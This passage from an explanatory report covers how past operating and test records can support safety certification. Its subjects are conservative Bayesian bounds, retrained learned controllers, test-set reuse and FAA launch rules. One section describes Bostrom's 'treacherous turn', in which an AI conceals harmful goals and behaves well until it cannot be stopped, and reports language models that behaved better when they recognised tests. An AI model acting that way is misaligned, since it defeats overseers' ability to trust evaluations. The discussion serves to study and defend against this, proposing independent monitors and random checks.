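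Daniels and Tudor base their case for DO-178C on a record of this kind. They say that in nearly thirty years, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that followed its predecessor, DO-178B, but failed to implement its own requirements correctly. This is impressive evidence about the process, but it does not cover software that correctly implements dangerous requirements, which they accept was the problem in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

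### No-worse-than claims

A developer who replaces one system with another for the same job can often make a more specific claim, that the new version is no worse than the old one. Regulators already rely on such claims. Littlewood and colleagues cite the FDA's "substantially equivalent" devices and French railway law, which requires any change to leave the system "globally at least equivalent" in safety. They ask how much such a claim is worth if the assessor is not certain it is true.

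They answer with conservative Bayesian inference, which looks for the worst case. Suppose the assessor knows the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and has a stated confidence that the new version's is no higher. If the claim is true, the new pfd is at most the old one. If it is false, nothing in these beliefs prevents the new version from failing every time. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the highest value that the expected new pfd can have:

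expected new pfd ≤ confidence × old pfd + (1 − confidence) × 1

This is the same as:

expected new pfd ≤ 1 − (1 − old pfd) × confidence

The expected pfd is also the assessor's probability that the new version will fail on its next demand. If the old pfd was 1 in 10,000 and the confidence is 99%, the term from the old version's record is 0.000099 and the term from the 1% doubt is 0.01, about a hundred times larger. The bound is their sum, about 1 in 100.

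| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Bound on the expected pfd |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 909 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

A more reliable old version would hardly lower the bound. Even if the old version's probability of failure on demand were 1 in a million, 99% confidence that the new version is at least as reliable would still give a bound of about 1 in 100. A developer in this position should therefore stop collecting evidence about the old version and work on the comparison.

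The bound is so high because it allows for the possibility that the new version never works, which a short test can make implausible. Extending the same example with Littlewood and colleagues' method gives a bound of about 1 in 2,200 after 10 successful demands, 1 in 7,300 after 100 and 1 in 9,600 after 1,000. The old record and a modest test together support a claim that neither could support alone, since 100 successes with no other evidence would be only weak evidence for a pfd of 1 in 10,000.

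However, no number of successes will take this bound below 1 in 10,000, because "no worse" includes "exactly as good" and the assessor has no stated reason to think the new version is better. The limit disappears if the old version might have been much better than could be proved from its record. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure the old pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure the new version is no worse. After 10,000 successes, the bound is still about 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also gives the old version a 50% chance of having no faults, the bound falls to about 1 in 27,000.

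Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on a no-worse-than claim. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious choice, because programmers more often improve a program than make it worse. At 50%, the bound in the example is 1 in 2 before any tests and about 1 in 350 after 100 successes, so an assessor who knows only that someone fixed a bug should give the old record much less credit.

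The developer's reason for expecting an improvement matters a great deal, and Salako and colleagues compare several. Better development methods will probably make the new version more reliable, but a good process can have a bad result. Adding an independent safety monitor is a stronger reason. If the monitor only ever adds protection, the new system can fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed, so its probability of failure on demand (pfd) cannot be higher. The remaining doubt is whether the monitor interferes with something else. The Therac-25 removed safeguards that the Therac-20 had, and the same reasoning would have shown that this could only add to the situations in which the machine was dangerous.

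### Why the old version is an optimistic starting point

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, but does not know exactly how good the old one was. Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to take the old version's range of possible pfds as the prior for the new version and then update it with the new version's tests, even though this may seem cautious.

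Suppose the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. An assessor who assumes the same odds for the new version expects a pfd of about 1 in 200. If the new version then passes 500 tests, a pfd of 1 in 100 becomes very unlikely, because a system that unreliable would pass all 500 less than 1% of the time. The expected pfd falls to about 1 in 6,000.

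But the developer may have improved the system only if the old version was bad, reducing its pfd from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. The new version is then never worse than the old one, and its expected pfd before testing is lower, at about 1 in 950. But a system with a pfd of 1 in 500 has a 37% chance of passing 500 tests, so passing them is much weaker evidence against that pfd. The expected pfd after the tests is about 1 in 1,600, nearly four times as high as under the supposedly cautious prior.

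The improvement turns an obviously bad system into a moderately bad one that tests are less likely to detect. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is certain of the improvement and the new version passes 100,000 tests. The old version's distribution would give an expected pfd of about 1 in 112,000, but the worst case is about 1 in 38,000. To use the old distribution, an assessor needs a reason to believe that the new version's possible pfds follow it, and certainty that the new version is better does not provide one.

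### Moving a system to new conditions

The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its surroundings change, as on Ariane 5. Salako and colleagues consider a company that has tested a driverless car in one city and wants to use it in another. The company is 90% confident that in each city the car causes a fatal event less than once in 10 billion miles. It wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate in the new city is below one in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in America. Without evidence from elsewhere, the car would have to drive about 75 million miles in the new city with no fatal event. When *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same kind of problem, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles in all.

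Miles in the old city can reduce the requirement if the company has good reason to think the new city is no more dangerous. In this example, raising confidence in that claim to 80% doesn't help, because the company is already 90% confident in the car. Raising it to 95% does help. But in the versions of the problem that Salako and colleagues compare, the old record is most useful at around 500 million miles. Beyond that, more safe miles in the old city reduce confidence in the car in the new city.

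This happens because the stated beliefs do not exclude a car that is superb in the first city and just below standard in the second. Each safe mile in the first city makes it more credible that the car is superb there, and in the worst case those beliefs allow, such a car is just below standard in the second. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody would believe this. They take such a result as a sign that the assessor may have left something out, such as evidence that the car's performance in one city is related to its performance in the other. If so, the remedy is to find and include that evidence, because more miles in the first city will not help.

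In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao estimated, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, how much an old record might support a claim about new conditions. They imagined a driverless vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, so they assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assumed 80% confidence that in each season the vehicle fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They wanted to support the claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

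With no winter record, 200 summer scenarios without failure give at least 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises this to about 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios without failure would have the same effect, so each old winter success counts for roughly an eighth of a new summer one.

This is a calculation from assumed inputs, not a measurement on the road, and the ratio would not hold for a longer record. Confidence levels off as winter scenarios accumulate, so 10,000 of them would count for fewer than 1,200 summer ones. The 90% is also a judgement. Fewer rainy days make summer easier, but there may be more cyclists and more glare. The argument works only for a move from winter to summer, because a company moving its vehicle the other way could hardly claim that the new conditions were no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes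 to the vehicle itself, such as software updates, for later work.

### Whether failures should carry over more readily

All these results concern old versions that never failed. Salako and colleagues say that failures in the old version still need study. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) covers failures only when they come from the same system as the successes. A certifier therefore has to reason less formally about how much of a failed prototype's record to carry over.

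There are good reasons to count an old version's failures as evidence about a new one more readily than its successes. A failure shows that the old version contained a fault, and if the new version reuses the same code, the fault is still there unless someone removed it. But a system can succeed despite having a fault if nothing triggers it, and different conditions may trigger it next time. Records also tend to understate failures, since people often leave minor ones unreported but seldom invent them.

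Failures are also more informative than successes when success is the normal result. In the example of the two processes, one safe mower raised the next mower's chance of being safe by 15 percentage points, and one unsafe mower lowered it by 22.5. Under Bayes' rule, the expected change in the assessor's estimate, averaged over the possible results, is zero, so the less likely result has to change the estimate more. For an early prototype that everyone expected to fail, success would be more informative, and failure gives the certifier little new information.

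An old failure should not count in full against a new version that no longer has the fault, but removing the fault depends on the developer having found the right cause. After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the manufacturer could not reproduce the failure. It suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The overdoses continued because the software faults were still there.

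*The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that if developers may dismiss any failure they can explain, no number of failures will count against them. To justify dismissing the failures, developers would have to find and fix the root cause of almost every one and show that each diagnosis was correct. A test that reproduces the original failure helps, but Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that passing tests shows only that a system is free of the bugs those tests can find. It may still have other bugs that differ only subtly from those.

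Even when a failure has been correctly diagnosed, it can still be evidence about the rest of the code. Daniels and Tudor cite research on a large numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no known defects. If a program has ten components and ten defects, they say, most likely two components contain all ten. If those two have five each, a developer who finds and fixes one defect has probably left four more in the same component. The certifier should therefore focus less on the particular fault than on the component that contained it, and ask whether the developer has inspected or rewritten that whole component.

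In Ladkin's continuation of the sensor story, the crash leaves the old software "disproven in use", and its half a million hours of operation do not count as evidence for the corrected version. But the fault was in the part that kept the error log, which was separate from the part that processed temperatures. The supplier rewrites the logging part and leaves the temperature part alone. It then satisfies the assessors with specifications, formal proofs and an analysis of how the two parts interact, and the new version starts to build its own record.

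A failure can also lose relevance because the conditions that caused it will not occur again. If a prototype mower slid down a wet slope and the developer now seeks certification only for flat lawns, the slide is little evidence about the new use. The certifier should apply the same test of similarity to failures as to successes. But the developer must then accept a certificate that excludes slopes, and show that the mower can recognise a slope and stop.

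## Can a learned controller be tuned to pass the tests its predecessors failed?

Developers can often tune a learned controller to pass a fixed set of tests, but it may still fail in situations that differ only slightly from them. The supplier of Ladkin's temperature sensor could rewrite the part that kept the error log without changing the rest of the program, but a trained neural network usually has no part that a developer can rewrite separately. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. If a learned mower drives into a pond, no line of code makes it do so, so developers usually add examples of ponds and train the network again.

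### Retraining as a fix

Retraining can change any of the weights, and each weight may affect how the network responds to many situations. After changing ordinary software, engineers run regression tests to check that whatever worked before still works. They can often test only the parts that the change could affect. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of such methods for robots, points out that this relies on changes having local effects, which is not a valid assumption in autonomous systems.

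*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example from drone racing. A network trained on four racetracks, one after another, learned to fly each track well, but whenever training moved to a new one, its success rate on the earlier tracks fell to zero and never recovered.

Developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained a driving model called ReCogDrive to cope with pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. Training only on newly generated scenes raised the model's error on its original driving data by 41.3%. Drawing half the examples from the original data limited the rise to 4.3%, and the model avoided pedestrians almost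 as well. A certifier should still ask what caused the 4.3% rise, because an average could increase that much if the car steers slightly less accurately everywhere or if it no longer recognises one uncommon kind of junction.

Replacing one network in a larger system can also make the system perform worse. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a simulated car in which one network processed the sensor data and another controlled the driving. They replaced the first with a network of the same design, trained on the same data from a different random starting point. The replacement mapped the car's surroundings almost exactly as well, yet the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100 because the new network encoded the same information in a way the driving network could not use. Retraining the driving network raised the score to 99.12, while adding a small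 conversion layer between the two networks instead raised it to 98.51.

That experiment covered a single manoeuvre, a turn into dense traffic, and any developer who tested the whole car would have noticed the problem. But it shows that good results for a retrained component do not replace testing the system that contains it. They are also weak evidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.

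Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the UK's defence laboratory, acknowledge that developers may struggle to trace a change in a learned component back to a requirement. They suggest compensating with more testing, including regression tests to show that the retrained version performs as well as the old one. They also suggest releasing the new version to a limited part of the fleet first. This is sensible, but the developer must then check that the old and new versions can operate safely alongside each other.

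### Building a scenario library

Suppose a learned mower runs over a garden hose. The developer reconstructs the event in a simulator and confirms that the controller fails there too. The developer then creates perhaps fifty related scenarios by varying the colour of the hose, the light and the angle of approach, and adds them to a library built from earlier failures. The developer has to test each new version of the controller on the whole library. If a version fails, the developer creates training examples that resemble the failures, retrains the network and runs the library again.

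*Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a way to produce the related scenarios for driving software. After an update, engineers can rerun them to find out whether the original cause of failure has persisted, weakened or disappeared. The method distinguishes a recurring cause from a recurring symptom, since a car might hit the same cyclist for a new reason. *CorrectAD* (2025) automates much of the retraining. One AI system analyses the failures and specifies new training data, and another generates that data as video.

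This kind of training can produce real improvement. Luo's team measured how often ReCogDrive failed at four levels of difficulty and generated more training scenes for the levels where it failed most. They tested the retrained model on 200 scenarios that they had not used for training or for any decision about it. At the critical moments in these scenarios, the share of planned paths that avoided the pedestrian rose from 39% to 76.5% after five rounds. For another model, AutoVLA, it rose from 26.1% to 57.9%.

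However, a controller can learn to pass by braking whether or not anyone is there. The training scenes included streets with a parked vehicle but no pedestrian, where the car should slow down and continue. When Luo and colleagues left these out in an earlier round of training, ReCogDrive's score rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But on streets without a pedestrian, the car now planned to cover only 22% of the distance an expert driver would, compared with 67% before. A library that contains only past collisions rewards this behaviour, since a mower that never left its charging dock would get a perfect score. Each scenario therefore needs a counterpart in which the correct action is to carry on.

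The form of the test matters as well. The scores above come from asking each model for a planned path at fixed moments while an expert drove. When AutoVLA itself drove in the simulator, it performed much worse after the same training than before, and its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. A certifier who saw only the scores for planned paths would have approved a change that more than doubled that rate. Further training, in which the model drove and the expert corrected it, reduced the rate to 12.3%.

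### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Suppose a mower mishandles 5% of the situations it meets. If a certifier tested it on 200 such situations chosen at random, it would have about a 1 in 28,500 chance of handling them all correctly, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that a mower's error rate is below 5%. But if the developer had trained the mower on those same 200 situations, it might have memorised the right responses without improving elsewhere, and a perfect score would be very weak evidence about how it handles other situations.

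Several recent experiments have measured how much performance drops when the tests become less familiar. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of simulated routes. One route in each pair contained a standard scenario from the simulator, and the other changed a single feature, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero when a wall, usually with a picture of a road on it, blocked the road. One of these models had a laser sensor that could detect the wall.

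A driver program with hand-written rules lost only 1.8%, which shows that a competent driver could pass the new scenarios. The comparison is unfair, however, because the program received exact information from the simulator and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle those scenarios. PlanT 2.0, a learned model that also received the exact positions of objects, is a better comparison. Its success rate still fell by almost a third, so poor perception cannot be the whole explanation.

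Robot arms have had similar problems. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' success rates on a standard set of household tasks fell from above 90% to zero under some changes, such as moving an object. When the researchers removed a bottle the robot was supposed to pick up, the robot reached for the bottle's usual place. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports falls from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to conditions such as the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position.

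Newer models can do considerably better. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives results for the model ABot-M0 on the same altered tasks, without extra training on them. The table compares success rates on familiar and altered tests.

| Controller and type of change | Familiar tests | Altered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seven driving models, average of all changes | 63% | 48% |
| PlanT 2.0, all changes | 85% | 58% |
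| ABot-M0, all changes | 97% | 80% |
| ABot-M0, camera moved | 97% | 66% |
| ABot-M0, different starting position | 97% | 61% |

The gap is therefore not fixed for learned controllers, so a certifier should measure it for the version submitted. An overall figure is not enough, because ABot-M0 handled 95% of the changes in lighting but only 61% of the changes in its own starting position.

### Withheld scenarios and fresh samples

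The most direct remedy is to test the controller on scenarios that its developer has never seen. Green's team did this with 40 new racetracks. Drones that had each trained on a single track completed none of them, while a drone that had trained on a constantly changing set of tracks succeeded 69.8% of the time. The single-track drones were faster on familiar tracks, so a certifier who tested only there would have preferred them. But 31 of the 40 new tracks came from the same method that generated the more versatile drone's training tracks, so they were not entirely unfamiliar to it. Green and colleagues have not established how well it would cope with moving gates or new kinds of obstacle.

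Withheld scenarios are useful only while they stay secret. The rules of *Fail2Drive* forbid training on its scenarios, but anyone can download them, so the benchmark depends on developers' honesty. The organisers of another driving benchmark, Bench2Drive, have replaced their test routes. According to *AgentMoT* (2026), the latest version has 220 routes, with different roads and events from the previous version's. For certification, it would be safer for the authority or an independent laboratory to write the scenarios and keep them secret.

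People who write scenarios can include only dangers they have thought of. A certifier can also test the new version on a fresh random sample of recent operation, for example by recreating 1,000 hours from the logs of mowers in customers' gardens. Unlike a library of past failures, this sample contains easy and difficult situations in their real proportions, so it can give a fair estimate of how often the mower fails. But it will contain few rare dangers, so the certifier still needs the library.

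Simulated tests also need checking against real-world tests. In the simulator, the version of ReCogDrive that had practised driving got safely past the pedestrian in 85.9% of trials, compared with 42.9% for the version before that practice. Luo's team then put both versions in a real van on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The practised version succeeded in two of five runs and the earlier version in four of five. Five runs each are too few to show which version is better, but they give no sign that the advantage in the simulator carried over to the van.

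### How a test set wears out

A developer can tune a controller to a withheld test without seeing any of the scenarios, because the scores contain information about which choices were right. Suppose that in each of 100 withheld scenarios, a mower has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and only one side is safe. The developer submits 100 versions that choose sides at random, and learns only the total score of each. By luck, some versions score above 50 and others below. The developer reverses the choices of those that scored below 50, then builds a final version that follows the majority vote of all 100. On average, this version will choose correctly in about 79 of the withheld scenarios, but it will still be right only half the time in new ones.

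No sensible developer would build a mower like this, but one who retrains a controller many times and keeps the highest-scoring version is also selecting partly for luck. This is related to the problem of repeated attempts at a final test, except that the developer also uses each result to design the next attempt.

Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the usual formula for the size of a test set when the versions do not depend on earlier test results:

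number of scenarios = ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here T is the number of versions, ε is the largest acceptable error in any measured failure rate, and δ is the acceptable chance that at least one measurement has a larger error. To measure one version's failure rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, the certifier needs about 26,500 scenarios. Testing 20 versions on the same set requires only about 41,500, because the number of versions appears inside a logarithm.

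The guarantee no longer holds if the developer uses the score of one version to design the next. The simplest way to restore it is to draw a new set of 41,500 scenarios for each version, or about 829,000 for all 20. That is a lot of testing for a margin of one percentage point, which would still be far too wide for a reactor protection system.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a cheaper method for reusing a withheld set many times with a mathematical guarantee against overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that the method compares the result on the developer's own data with the result on the withheld data. If the two are similar, the developer receives only the first result and so learns almost nothing about the withheld set. If they differ, the developer receives the withheld result with some random noise added. Each disagreement therefore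 reveals a little about the withheld set, which eventually becomes unreliable as a test. The number of disagreements it can tolerate before then grows with the square of its size, so a set ten times as large could tolerate roughly a hundred times as many.

A certifier could apply the same idea without the mathematics by limiting the number of submissions, reporting only a pass or a fail, and replacing the scenarios after a set number of failures. But a certifier who discovers that a mower runs over sleeping cats cannot reasonably keep the details from its developer. The certifier should then move that scenario to the library and write a replacement.

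### Controllers that might recognise a test

All these remedies assume that a controller behaves in a withheld test as it would in use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned this assumption for very capable AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which driverless trucks and military drones occasionally cause accidents. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a far more capable system, test it in a confined environment and release it because it behaves well.

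Bostrom objects that the record may stop being a guide just when it seems most convincing. A system with harmful goals that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. He calls the change in behaviour a "treacherous turn", and sums up the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The earlier systems could not have concealed their goals, so their record is no evidence about a system that can, much as Ariane 4's record was no guide to Ariane 5's higher velocities. Good behaviour in the test would not show that a system is safe either, since safe and dangerous systems would both pass.

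He adds that a system might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigated would believe they had learned something and trust its successor more. In that case, even a well-documented history of failure and repair could mislead a certifier.

The philosopher John Danaher objected on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), that this argument seems to imply that no amount of testing could ever rule out a treacherous turn, and that a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. He suspects that Bostrom would count a large body of reassuring evidence heavily against the possibility, but notes that the chapter does not say so. His objection is a good reason not to treat every successful test as suspicious, but it does not make the tests more informative. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as what the system can do and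 how it acquired its goals.

That evidence is reassuring for most of today's controllers. To carry out Bostrom's strategy, a system would need to recognise a test, have a goal that its testers would reject, and plan far enough ahead to conceal it. ReCogDrive works from a camera image, a navigation command and about a second and a half of the car's recent movements, and it plans four seconds ahead. The robot arms that reached for a missing bottle also made the same movements when Zhou's team replaced the instruction with meaningless letters. These systems failed because they had memorised too much, and nothing in the results suggests they were hiding anything. A reactor protection program that compares a few readings with fixed limits is even less likely to carry out such a strategy.

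The argument could apply to a controller that relies on a large general-purpose AI model for its decisions, especially if the model can reason at length and remember earlier sessions. An example is a model that plans missions for a fleet of drones. Such models may already meet the first of the three conditions. In 2025, researchers found that leading language models could often tell tests from real use, and that some misbehaved less when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. These findings show that good behaviour in a recognisable test can overstate how well a model will behave in use, though they do not show that the models had long-term hidden goals.

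A certifier could check whether the model can distinguish recordings of tests from recordings of real operation. If it can, the certifier should give less weight to the test results and more to random checks during real operation, which would be harder for the model to recognise. The developer could also add an independent monitor that uses simple written rules to keep the drones inside a permitted area, whatever the model's output. The certifier could then test the monitor as ordinary software, and the safety of people outside that area would depend much less on whether the model behaves the same way in operation as it did in its tests.

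## How does US rocket licensing turn a flight record into a failure probability?

A company that wants a US licence to launch a rocket must estimate how likely the rocket is to fail, and it must count earlier failures even if it has fixed their causes. This requirement is in section 450.131 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licensing rules (eCFR, *Safety Requirements*). If a vehicle or stage has flown fewer than two times, the company must account for all earlier flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". After two flights, it must account for every flight of the vehicle itself, including mishaps and anomalies. These rules have covered all US launch and reentry licensing since March 2026 (FAA, 2026).

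The regulation lets the company choose the method. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft advisory circular (AC 450.131-1), describes methods that the agency would accept. The notice *AC 450.131-1 Probability of Failure* (2025) invited comments on the draft until 24 September 2025. In April 2026, the agency's list of issued circulars, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, did not yet include it.

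### The purpose of the estimate

An operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 0.0001, or one in 10,000 launches. Separate limits protect each individual (a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty) and aircraft (a one in a million chance of a hit by dangerous debris). In simplified form, the main calculation is:

expected casualties = probability of failure × expected casualties if the rocket fails

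A full analysis does this for each phase of flight and each kind of failure, then adds up the results. A rocket with a 70% chance of failing may cause no more than one casualty per 7,000 failures on average. At 7%, the limit is one per 700. A company can therefore get a licence for a very unreliable rocket by launching it over empty ocean, and even a rocket certain to fail could meet the main limit if its failure endangered almost nobody.

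The FAA judges the rocket and its route together, so an operator with a bad record can either improve the record or move people out of danger. The reactor's certification, by contrast, required the protection software itself to reach a stated reliability.

However unlikely a failure is, the operator must also meet one of three conditions in each phase of flight: be able to abort the flight, show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, or demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough. Without this requirement, a company could fly over a city and argue that a disaster there was too improbable to matter, a claim that a short flight record cannot support.

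When the flight record is uncertain, the FAA wants operators to choose the estimate that implies a higher risk to people. Its example is a two-stage rocket whose failures seem to be split equally between the stages, with an uncertainty of ten percentage points. Launches from California expose more people during the first stage, and launches from Florida expose more during the second. For the same rocket, the operator should therefore assign 60% of failures to the first stage when launching from California and 60% to the second stage when launching from Florida.

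Software must be checked separately, even when a rocket has a good flight record. Under section 450.141, a developer that reuses safety-related software must have a policy for verifying the software's safety requirements again, which is the check that Ariane 501's reused software needed.

### Scoring a flight

When estimating failure probability, the FAA counts a flight as a failure if the vehicle does not complete a phase of normal flight, or if an anomaly shows that a stage or its debris could come down outside the normal path, on that mission or a similar future one. A mission can therefore fail without counting against the rocket, for example if the rocket delivers a satellite correctly but the satellite then does not work. If a rocket badly underperforms but still reaches orbit because its payload was light, the FAA would count that as a failure, since the same rocket with a heavier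 payload might have fallen back to Earth.

The operator scores each phase of a flight as a success, a failure or a partial failure. In one of the FAA's examples, a booster (the first stage) lands and is then lost to a fuel leak that could have destroyed it during either of two earlier burns. The operator may count each of those burns as half a failure and half a success. Test damage that falls under an agreed exception counts as neither a success nor a failure.

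A phase that never began gets no score, because the flight provided no evidence about it. Suppose a two-stage rocket flies ten times. The first stage fails on four flights, and the second stage fails on three of the remaining six. The second stage has failed on 30% of all flights but on 50% of the flights that reached it. If the developer now fixes the first stage completely, the overall failure rate should fall from 70% to 50%, not to 30%. The regulation requires operators to account for the difference between the second stage's two rates. An early failure can hide faults that appear only later in the flight, so a developer who has just fixed an early failure should expect some new ones.

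### Similar vehicles and weights

The FAA recommends choosing similar vehicles by comparing the vehicles themselves, the developers' approach to reliability, and their organisations. Relevant features include propellants, control systems, the rigour of testing, staff turnover and safety culture. Companies that follow what the FAA calls a "fail fast, fail forward" approach generally have more failures on their initial flights than those that try to remove weaknesses before launch, as US government programmes have traditionally done.

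An applicant can see little of another company's safety culture, so the FAA accepts indirect evidence, such as the value of the payloads customers entrusted to a rocket. This evidence is rather weak, but the agency also expects the applicant to check whether each criterion separates reliable rockets from unreliable ones in the data. A criterion that makes no visible difference should not affect the estimate, which partly answers Littlewood's complaint that little data connects good practice with reliability.

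Each past flight can then receive a weight from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (as relevant as a flight of the same vehicle). Minor changes do not normally reduce the weight, and the FAA regards fixes made after a mishap as part of a vehicle's ordinary evolution. A developer who wants an old failure to count for less must have enough evidence that the corrective action works. Weapons programmes give similar partial credit for a fix, but the FAA starts by assuming no credit.

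Earlier flights may count for less, or not at all, after a developer makes a major change, such as enlarging a stage, changing the type of propulsion or moving from piloted to autonomous control. Giving piloted flights less weight or none is sensible because the pilot may have prevented failures that the new computer would not prevent, or caused some that it would avoid.

The FAA's examples of minor changes include "refining guidance algorithms", but changes of this kind are harder to classify. Adjusting one formula may well be minor, while retraining a neural network may not be. An applicant with a learned controller should therefore have to show that the change was minor before counting its earlier flight record at full weight.

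### The first two flights of new developers

A table in the draft circular lists the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators. The FAA grouped the flights by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new.

| Group | Failures | Successes | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| High | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Medium | 4 | 23 | 15% |
| Low | 5 | 21 | 19% |

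The overall figure of 28% is nearly three times the 10% that Cross and Vesely found for experienced developers. The "high" group presumably consists of developers with no earlier rocket and a new engine, which is how the FAA describes a "brand new" developer elsewhere in the draft. The "medium" group did slightly better than the "low" one, but the FAA concludes that the two overlap too much to treat separately. Together, the two groups failed on 9 of 53 flights, or 17%.

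To compare the groups, the FAA uses a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each failure probability is. Its two parameters are the number of failures plus a half and the number of successes plus a half. For the worst group, this gives Beta(10.5, 4.5). The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, which is 70%, and there is a 90% chance that the true failure probability lies between about 50% and 87%.

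Even that range is probably too narrow, because the fourteen flights may represent only about seven rockets, and the first two flights of one rocket can share a fault. Choosing groups after seeing the results can also mislead, because some way of dividing the flights will always produce a striking difference. In this case, though, anyone might have guessed beforehand that a first rocket with an untried engine would do badly.

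### Falcon 1

SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights, between 2006 and 2008, and reached orbit on its fourth. Section 450.131 did not exist then, but the record illustrates its method. SpaceX was a new developer with a new engine, so the obvious starting point is the worst group.

The FAA describes Bayesian updating as a common way to combine a rocket's own flights with those of similar vehicles. With a Beta distribution, the assessor adds the number of new failures to the first parameter and the number of new successes to the second. Falcon 1's first four flights, three failures and a success, turn Beta(10.5, 4.5) into Beta(13.5, 5.5), whose mean gives an estimated failure probability of 71%. SpaceX flew the rocket once more, successfully, before retiring it, which would have lowered the estimate to 67.5%. Five more successes instead of one would have given Beta(13.5,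 10.5) and an estimate of 56%.

The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Other flights included | Before the first flight | After three failures and a success | After five more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| All new developers | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| None | 50% | 70% | 35% |

In the first row, the three failures raise the estimate only from 70% to 75%, because the assessor expected them, and the single success lowers it to 71%. In the second row, the 67 flights of other new rockets far outweigh Falcon 1's own four. The resulting estimate of 31% would be far too low for a rocket that had failed three times out of four. To guard against this, the FAA advises that the prediction should not normally be below the vehicle's own failure frequency, which was 75% after four flights. Even the first row's 71% would therefore be slightly too low.

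The first row probably includes some double counting too, since Falcon 1's first two flights are likely among the fourteen in the worst group. Removing them would lower the final figure from 56% to 52%.

The weights also affect the estimate, and the weight given to other companies' flights can matter more than the weight given to failures that have since been fixed. Suppose SpaceX had proved its fixes well enough for the assessor to halve the weight of its three failures. After nine flights, the estimate would be 53% instead of 56%. If the assessor instead kept those failures at full weight and gave each flight by another company a weight of 0.2, the estimate would be 43%. A regulator should therefore examine the choice and weighting of similar vehicles at least as closely as the claims about fixes.

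### When a failure calls the method into question

After each failure, the operator can check whether the prediction was too optimistic. Under the FAA's test, the operator should review the method if:

flights since the previous failure < 1 / (1.5 × predicted probability of failure)

In the FAA's example, a rocket fails on flights 10 and 40, and the predicted failure probability for flight 40 was 8%. The gap of 30 flights is above the threshold of 8.3, so no review is necessary. Falcon 1 failed on its first two flights, a gap of one. An assessor who had started from the record of all new developers would have predicted about a 30% chance of failure on the second flight. That gives a threshold of 2.2, so the second failure would have triggered a review of the prediction. Starting from the worst group would have given a prediction of 72% and a threshold of 0.93, so no review would have been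 needed.

It would also raise many false alarms. If a rocket's true failure probability is 5% and the operator predicts 5%, the next failure will come soon enough to trigger a review about 49% of the time. If the prediction is above two in three, nothing can trigger a review, because the threshold is less than one flight. Two failures are too little evidence to justify much more than a review, and the FAA calls the check a "checkpoint" and leaves the outcome of the review open.

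### Starship's mishaps and licences

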